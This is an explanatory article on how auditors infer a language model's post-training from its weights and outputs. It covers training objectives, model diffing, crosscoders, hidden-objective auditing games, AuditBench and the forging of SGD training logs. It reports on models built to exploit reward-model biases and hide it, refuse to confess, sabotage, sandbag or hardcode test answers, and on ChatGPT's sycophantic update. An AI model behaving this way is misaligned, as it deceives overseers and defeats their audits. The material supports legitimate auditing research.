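# Inferring how a language model was post-trained from its weights and behavior

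## What post-training does and what an auditor can examine

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its developer first pre-trains the network on a very large collection of general text. Post-training is all the training after that, and is meant to shape how the model answers and acts. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some requests and writes in a certain manner. Outsiders usually see only the resulting model and what the developer publishes about the process.

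Developers often announce that they trained a model under a particular oversight method, meaning a procedure for judging the model's outputs during training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that it uses the document "at various stages of the training process". InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) lists rankings of responses among the resulting synthetic data. To check such a claim, an auditor who has only the finished model must infer the training process from the model's outputs and its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior). How much the auditor can infer depends on how each training method changes the weights.

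### Four training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ in a dataset $D$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make those answers more probable:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. SFT trains on demonstrations, so a person or another model has to write every answer first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. For the SFT data, a team of about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.

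Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. On these rankings they trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. For each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. The language model then writes answers of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts it toward answers with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective as

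$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The last term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. RLHF uses rankings to train the reward model and only prompts after that. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the PPO stage.

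Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most weight in the update. DPO uses a fixed set of labeled pairs and needs no new answers during training, though in theory it has the same optimum as RLHF.

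Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the current model writes a group of $G$ answers, a grader gives them scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes every token of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and it clips the change to limit how far one batch can move the model. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the rewards from that group do not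 change the model. Adding ten points to every score or doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO trains on prompts and scores for the model's own new answers. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each.

An algorithm's name does not fully specify how a model was trained. GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* includes a KL penalty, whereas *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier, a program that checks the answer. A more durable distinction is between training on a fixed dataset and training on text the model has just generated. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) places DPO in the first category and PPO and GRPO in the second, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) organizes the whole field by this distinction. Current recipes typically involve SFT, DPO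 and reinforcement learning, according to *WildTrace* (2026), so the auditor of a finished model must examine the accumulated effect of several stages.

### Where the judge comes in

None of the four formulas has a term for the oversight method. *DeepSeekMath* makes it easy to see why, because it writes the update of every method in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

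The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make token $o_t$ of answer $o$ more probable after question $q$. The gradient coefficient $GC$ sets how far the weights move and whether they move along that direction or against it. It is always 1 in SFT, while in GRPO it is the advantage plus a correction from the KL penalty. A judge can affect training only by deciding which answers enter the data or by supplying the scores and labels from which the algorithm computes the coefficient. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method used both. As Anthropic describes it, the model first learns to critique and revise its own responses according to written principles, and training then uses AI feedback to evaluate outputs.

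The judge affects the weights only through the scores it gives. A long debate between two AI systems and a hasty glance by one contractor would produce the same updates and the same model if they led to the same scores on the same answers. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal, even though it may contain errors. Its example is PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked individual steps of mathematical solutions, and roughly 20% of the annotations are still incorrect.

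Some oversight methods change the form of the training signal. If a grader scores only the final answer, GRPO gives every token in that answer the same advantage. If the grader scores each reasoning step, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so two halves of one answer can have advantages of opposite sign. Step-by-step grading could therefore affect the model in a way that outcome grading does not, while replacing one outcome grader with another that gives similar scores would not change the form of the signal.

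This also gives a precise sense to the suspicion that a developer's oversight is for show. Application of an oversight method is *genuine* when the method's verdicts set the training signal as the developer claims. It is *nominal* when the developer ran or announced the method but its verdicts had little or no effect on that signal. Suppose the reward for answer $i$ is $r_i=u_i+w\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is the oversight method's score, $w$ its weight and $u_i$ everything else that counts. Under GRPO the advantage is proportional to

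$$(u_i-\bar{u})+w\,(s_i-\bar{s})$$

with bars for the group averages. The method can run on every single answer and still hardly matter, because $w$ is tiny, because it gives nearly all answers the same score, or because $u$ varies so much more that it decides the ranking alone.

Something like this has happened by accident. In a May 2025 post, OpenAI explained why its April 25 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too ready to please. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. By this account, the main grader lost influence although nobody removed it. The case falls somewhere between genuine and nominal, and many real recipes probably do too, since developers mix several rewards and adjust the mixture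 as they go.

### What the auditor may hold

Audits differ greatly in what the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as token probabilities), white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune) and outside-the-box access (documents, code, training data and internal findings). Four kinds of artifact matter most for inferring post-training.

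At a minimum, an auditor needs access to the model's text outputs. With these, the auditor can measure habits, such as answer length or refusal rate, and compare them with those of other models on the same prompts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. But an auditor can't test every possible input, so the findings depend on which prompts the auditor thought to try. Casper and colleagues add that queries alone do not separate the model from the input and output filters around it, so a refusal may come from post-training or from a filter. External evaluators often get no more access than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that their access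 is often brief as well. For example, two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

Token probabilities let the auditor measure how likely the model is to produce a given text, even one it has never produced. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these probabilities as the basic quantities for testing what a model has trained on. Its method for fine-tuning data also assumes that the auditor can query the model as it was before fine-tuning. The auditor can then compute $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for any answer, the same ratio that appears in the DPO loss, and see which answers training made more likely. Developers have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, since Charnock and colleagues point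 out that they can expose architectural details such as the size of hidden layers.

With the final weights, an auditor can examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. This can make a large difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training can change how a model interprets a question while leaving the knowledge needed to answer it in the network. An auditor who saw only the outputs might conclude that the knowledge was gone. An auditor with the weights still has to choose which inputs to run. *Watch the Weights* (2025) ran a million chat transcripts through three open-weight models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and picked out the transcripts that aligned most and least with particular internal directions. This method can detect only behaviors that occur in the transcripts, so it would miss a hidden trigger that none of them contains.

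An auditor can isolate one stage of training by using earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones shows what changed between them. Being able to query an earlier checkpoint also helps, even without access to its weights. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tried to identify the 20% of test items on which Tülu-3 70B, an open model, changed its answers most under pressure from a user. A list drawn from the model's own preceding DPO checkpoint had a precision of 0.90, meaning that 90% of the items on it were also on the final model's list. A list from a sibling model, trained from the same base by another route, had a precision of 0.50. This is a strong reason for auditors to request the actual predecessor and not accept a similar model instead.

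None of these artifacts records the training process. According to Casper and colleagues, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the developer's methodology, data or source code; that requires outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defines white-box access more broadly, to include the training procedure and source code. An auditor who reports "white-box access" should therefore say which definition they mean.

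### Four questions of rising difficulty

"How did the developer train this model?" is really several questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

The easiest thing for an auditor to infer is which model the developer started from. Post-training usually takes far less computation than pre-training. For InstructGPT, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3, according to *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026). Computation is only a rough guide to how much of a network changes, but an auditor can reasonably expect much of the starting model to survive.

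Identifying which algorithm the developer used is harder, because the auditor must explain the change in the weights, and several training stages may have contributed to it. Identifying the training data is harder still, because a single example adds one term to a sum over thousands or millions, and other examples may push the weights in almost the same direction.

The last and usually hardest question is who or what judged the data, and a claim about oversight raises this question. An auditor can infer the judge only from its choices, and another judge might have made the same ones. The InstructGPT study provides some evidence that differences between judges can be hard to detect. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and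 those of the group left out with 69.6%. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. However, they had all passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, and a program that checks sums would differ from them far more. An eccentric judge could be easier to identify than an ordinary dataset, so the order of difficulty is only a rule of thumb.

### How much a signature proves

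An auditor who finds a telling feature in a model needs a way to say how telling it is. Call a *signature* any measurable feature that is more likely under one training method than under another. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are two rival accounts of the training and $S$ is the observation of the signature, Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(M_1\mid S)}{P(M_2\mid S)}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\times\frac{P(S\mid M_1)}{P(S\mid M_2)}$$

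The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the signature is under $M_1$ than under $M_2$. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't change the odds.

A trait is strong evidence of a training method only if it is much less common among models trained in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of models trained with DPO favor bulleted lists, and so do 80% of models trained with SFT alone. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and seeing the habit moves an auditor who began at even odds from 50% to about 53% confidence in DPO. If only 3% of the SFT models had the habit, the ratio would be 30 and the auditor would reach about 97%. To learn how common a trait is under other training, the auditor must measure many such models, including reruns of a single recipe, which also differ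 somewhat from one another.

Several weak signatures together still provide only modest evidence. Five signatures with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each give a combined ratio of about 1.8, and only if they are independent given the training method. Long answers, headings and bulleted lists may all result from a single preference in the preference data, in which case they should count as little more than one signature. A missing signature can be stronger evidence than a present one. With the figures above, a model is twice as likely to avoid lists if it was trained with SFT alone (20% against 10%).

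Genuine and nominal oversight are harder to tell apart than DPO and SFT. Under $M_1$, the announced method set the scores; under $M_2$, it ran in the background while a cheaper grader set them. If the cheaper grader would have agreed with the announced method on nearly every answer, almost any feature of the finished model is about as probable under $M_2$ as under $M_1$. The likelihood ratio then stays near 1, and the auditor is left with the prior odds, which have to come from a source other than the model.

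## The view that training leaves traces an auditor can read

Some researchers think an auditor can learn a good deal by comparing a model before and after training, which they call *model diffing*. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) reason that because fine-tuning uses so much less compute than pre-training, it probably makes subtle changes and mostly reweights behaviors the network already had. Examining only those changes is a much smaller job than explaining the entire network. Diffing may also spare the auditor from guessing which prompts will bring out an unusual trait, because training on one subject can shift a model's internal state even when it processes text about something else.

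### Subtracting the activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer outputs a list of numbers, an *activation*, which represents the text so far. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They took the activations of the middle layer at the first five tokens and subtracted one from the other:

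$$\delta_j = h_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}$$

Here $j$ is the token's position in the text. They then averaged $\delta_j$ over all the samples, which leaves the shift the samples have in common.

The average difference is still thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers interpreted it in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model's processing of a short prompt that repeats tokens in a pattern, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds a scaled copy of the difference at every position while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the difference encodes. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

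They tested this method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as invented rules for baking cakes. Six had learned bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which made them misbehave more widely, and six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret. The last was the cat model. For each model, an AI agent built on GPT-5 received the ADL results and could send five prompts to both versions of the model. It had to describe what the fine-tuning was for. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had the broad subject right.

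The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. An agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%. Even an ADL agent that sent no prompts scored at least 2 on 82%.

For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers also tried subtracting the activations of the original pre-trained model, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning that followed it. The agent did about as well as before. An auditor who can't obtain the immediate predecessor may therefore still detect a narrow final stage, but the result also suggests that such a stage can obscure the broader training before it.

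Minder and colleagues suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by keeping the idea of cake active all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the difference with the corresponding part from the base model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

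If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text into a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts none of the agents averaged above 2. In one small Llama model, a tenth was enough to remove the trace, though that model also learned the false facts less well. Chat training, which covers many subjects and purposes, left little or no detectable trace. This evidence suggests that ADL works well for detecting a developer's narrow addition to a model and poorly for detecting the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

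### Looking at the outputs instead

Later work suggests that part of this failure lies in the tool. Diff Mining compares *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. For a token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

At each position in a collection of ordinary text, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most, typically the top 100. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A thousand samples of 30 tokens each are usually enough. The method can find changes that reading the outputs would miss, because a token such as "cake" might appear on most of the lists and still be so improbable that the model never writes it. It needs both models' logits but not their weights.

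Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens than ADL did at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data, and an agent given their tokens also scored higher. An auditor who finds no traces with one diffing method therefore has only weak evidence that there are none.

They also clustered the tokens for a model trained on false facts about baking and Python code. One cluster contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic training documents. That cluster reflects the format of the data rather than the facts the model learned.

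Other groups have extended the approach. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also works from output scores and reports recovering implanted names and numbers word for word, which starts to overlap with the recovery of training documents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates activation differences into sentences, which named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. The method did worse than ADL on the models trained on bad advice, perhaps because its descriptions were mostly about the format of the data. Anyone who compares two models in enough ways will also find some differences by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to guard against these false alarms, which is to form hypotheses from one set of outputs and then test them blind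 on held-back prompts.

### Crosscoders and their artifacts

A *crosscoder* is a more elaborate tool, and it has found traces of ordinary chat training. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry ideally stands for one concept. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models:

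$$\tilde{h}^{\mathrm{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\mathrm{base}}+b^{\mathrm{base}},\qquad \tilde{h}^{\mathrm{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}+b^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

The number $f_j(x)$ measures how active concept $j$ is on text $x$, and it is the same for both models. The vectors $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ represent the concept in each model, and the $b$ terms are constants. If $d_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ has zero length and $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ does not, the concept appears to exist only in the chat model, so post-training seems to have added it.

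Many of these apparent additions were false. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active concepts small. For each concept the original crosscoder pays

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|\right)$$

If a concept contributes only a little to the base model's activations, the penalty can push its base vector to zero even though the concept is present. The researchers call this *complete shrinkage*. Storing a shared concept twice, as one entry for the base model and another for the chat model, also adds no more penalty than storing it once, a problem they call *latent decoupling*. In both cases, an auditor would conclude that post-training added a concept the base model already had.

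To detect false additions, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only entry could help reconstruct the base model's activations. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, most of the 3,176 chat-only entries failed this check. A different rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text and doesn't directly penalize the length of their vectors.

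The corrected entries affect the model's behavior. The researchers took the 3,176 entries that looked most specific to the chat model, added some of them to the base model's activations, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, adding the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's outputs, and adding the other half closed 6%. Many entries are also easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's feelings.

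Crosscoders are therefore the best evidence for this view that broad post-training can leave readable traces, but they don't capture all of its effects. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behavior as the dictionary did. The method also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that became active in new situations.

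### The hidden-objective game

To test whether such tools help an investigation, researchers need a model with a secret that they know and the auditors don't. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

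Four teams are too few to show which kind of access determined the outcome. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game many times with chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It solved the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents working in parallel. The interpretability tools and the data search were critical to solving it. An outside auditor rarely has the training data, so these rates probably overstate what someone could infer from the finished model. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game, which may inflate the rates further.

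Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Auditors could get information about the original model's biases by having it write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or describe the assistant in the third person (11.4%), but both methods almost always failed on the replica. A sparse autoencoder was more promising, because one of its features became active where the model exploited a bias, although that feature also responds to technical text in general.

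Diff Mining got further on the replica. In a single pass over ordinary text, it surfaced tokens such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, which Kocher and colleagues matched to at least a third of the 52 biases. However, they already had the list of biases. The tokens would give an auditor without that list a good place to start, but one who saw only "aluminum" and "calcium" would still have to discover that the model tends to add atomic numbers in parentheses.

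### AuditBench

Successfully auditing one model is weak evidence that auditing works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, skepticism about AI regulation or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either by SFT on cleaned-up answers or by KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method that learns from separate sets of good and bad answers.

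An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised the rate to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well. On average, the white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess, but slightly lowered it on models trained with KTO. The white-box tools all analyzed a single model without subtracting an earlier checkpoint, so these results don't show how well diffing works.

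The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the document-and-SFT models and 22.2% with the models trained using example conversations and KTO. On that hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues say they don't know which group best resembles future frontier models, and conclude that researchers should test auditing tools on several kinds of model.

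Some of the failures were the agent's own, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint that the model was hardcoding answers to tests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

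Results from other exercises are just as mixed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, though nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Kocher and colleagues describe a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, in which the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

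### What was taught and how

These studies mostly recover what a model learned, such as a subject, a fact, a secret word or a habit, so critics can accept all of the results and still object that they don't show how the model was trained. AuditBench counts a run as a success if the agent names the behavior, and the ADL graders looked for the subject and details of the fine-tuning. Neither evaluation required the agent to identify whether the training had used SFT or KTO, or who had judged the answers.

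The training was usually narrow as well, as researchers who favor this approach acknowledge. Minder and colleagues, who developed ADL, warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues make a similar point about their own 56 models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise a statistical objection in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, arguing that a difference between checkpoints means little until the auditor knows how much two runs of the same recipe would differ.

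An auditor of the replica of the hidden-objective model could read a trace correctly and still be wrong about what was rewarded in training. To build the DPO data, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had a classifier score each answer by how many of the biases it exploited. They held out five biases and removed every example to which one of the five applied, so the classifier never rewarded them in the data that DPO used. But the model had already been trained on synthetic documents describing those five, and DPO made it exploit them more. When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on Spanish text, words for colors came up, which matches one of the five, a supposed preference for color words in Spanish answers. An auditor could rightly infer from this that the model had learned the bias, but would be wrong to infer that the classifier had rewarded color words.

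## The view that a finished model cannot prove how it was made

The model's color-word habit could have come from a classifier that rewarded the bias, or only from training on text that described it. Skeptics about forensic inference think this kind of ambiguity is normal. They argue that many training processes can produce the same weights, or weights too similar to tell apart, so examining a finished model can't prove which process produced it.

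The most literal version of the argument comes from research on machine unlearning. Under privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company may have to remove the data's effect from a model it has already trained. It can retrain the model without the data or adjust the weights to approximate the result of retraining. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how an outsider could check that the company had done either.

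### Forging a training log

Neural networks usually learn by some form of minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, computes a gradient for each one and moves the weights by the average:

$$w_{t+1}=g(w_t,B_t)=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t;x_i)$$

Here $B_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$, $b$ is the number of examples in it, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the owner logs every checkpoint and minibatch, a verifier can load $w_t$, repeat the step on $B_t$, and accept the step if the result is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the logged $w_{t+1}$. The verifier needs this tolerance because computers round numbers slightly differently.

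A *forging map* takes a log made from dataset $D$ and returns one with the same checkpoints but with minibatches $B'_t$ from another dataset $D'$, such that at every step

$$\|w_{t+1}-g(w_t,B'_t)\|\le\varepsilon$$

If $D'$ lacks the data that the company promised to erase, the company can submit the forged log without changing the model.

Two different minibatches can produce the same update. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $wx$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$, the gradient for one example is $(wx-y)x$. The weight starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the true minibatch contains the examples $(x,y)=(1,3)$ and $(2,4)$, the gradients are −2 and −4, their average is −3, and the weight moves to 1.3. A minibatch of $(1,4)$ and $(3,4)$ shares no example with the true one, but both its gradients are −3, so it also moves the weight to 1.3.

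The match holds only at that checkpoint. At $w=1.3$, the true minibatch would move the weight to 1.525 and the substitute would move it to 1.45. A forger therefore needs the original checkpoints, which the model's owner has, and must find a new substitute at every step.

Larger minibatches make near matches more common. Thudi and colleagues treat the update from one randomly drawn example as a random quantity with mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies at least $\varepsilon$ away from $\mu$ with probability at most $q=\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. Two minibatches that both fall within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If $D$ and $D'$ are independent samples from one distribution, and $D'$ contains $n$ minibatches, the probability of forging a whole log of $m$ steps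 to within $2\varepsilon$ is at least

$$\left[(1-q)(1-q^{\,n})\right]^m$$

with $q$ taken at the checkpoint where the variance is largest. This bound approaches 1 as $b$ grows. The authors also prove that an owner who can choose $b$ and collect data indefinitely can enlarge almost any dataset into one that an entirely separate dataset forges, however small the verifier's tolerance.

The guarantee is strong only for very large minibatches. With $\sigma^2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, a thousand steps and a large $n$, the bound is practically zero for minibatches of 1,000, about 0.37 for minibatches of 100,000, and 0.99 only at ten million. Because it is a lower bound, forging may still work at ordinary sizes, and it seemed to work in Thudi and colleagues' experiment. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To replace a minibatch that contained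 an unwanted image, they drew many random minibatches from the remaining images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the error was about $10^{-6}$.

They conclude that unlearning has a clear meaning only at the level of the algorithm. A model's owner can offer evidence of having run a particular procedure under outside scrutiny, but no property of the weights shows that the data are gone. They suggest verifiable computation, which would prove that a computation used certain data. But they point out that an owner could run it on forged data too, so an auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

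### Exact and approximate forgery

In the one-weight case, the substitute gave exactly the same update. If its first example had been $(1,4.001)$, the weight would have moved to 1.30005, and a verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 would still have accepted the substitute. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes a system for verifiable unlearning, calls a forgery *exact* when the error is zero and *approximate* when it is small but positive.

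*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and four colleagues, uses this distinction to rebut the forging argument. It gives conditions under which no other set of samples could have produced exactly the same update. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint. Every checkpoint the researchers sampled met the conditions, including some the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), lists 55 such checkpoints from three small image classifiers, with arithmetic at 26 bits of precision.

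Intuitively, this result depends on linear independence. Two different minibatches of equal size from one dataset have the same average gradient only if the individual gradients are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Such combinations are easy to find when the model has one weight. In a network with tens of thousands of weights, the two averages must match in every coordinate at once, which is impossible if the gradients are linearly independent.

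A forger who invents examples has more freedom than one who must pick them from a dataset. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) find that infinitely many minibatches may share a gradient if the examples can contain any real numbers. Finding such a minibatch made of valid examples, such as images whose pixel values are integers from 0 to 255, is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. Text is also discrete, so a forger of language-model data would probably have similar trouble.

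In practice, a verifier often can't insist on exact equality. A computer can get a different result for the same sum if it adds the terms in another order, and graphics processors order the terms partly for speed. When Suliman and colleagues repeated training steps on the same hardware with deterministic settings, they found no error, but moving between two types of processor gave errors of around $10^{-6}$. A verifier who set the tolerance using one type of processor could therefore reject an accurate log from another.

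Even so, the known forging methods mostly failed. When the forger had to replace an entire minibatch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error Suliman and colleagues measured. That figure was about 100 times in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Replacing one example in a minibatch of 100 was easier, and in bfloat16 the resulting error was sometimes no larger than rounding error. Examples the model already predicted well were the easiest to replace because their gradients are small. An owner can therefore most plausibly deny using data that hardly affected the model at that point in training.

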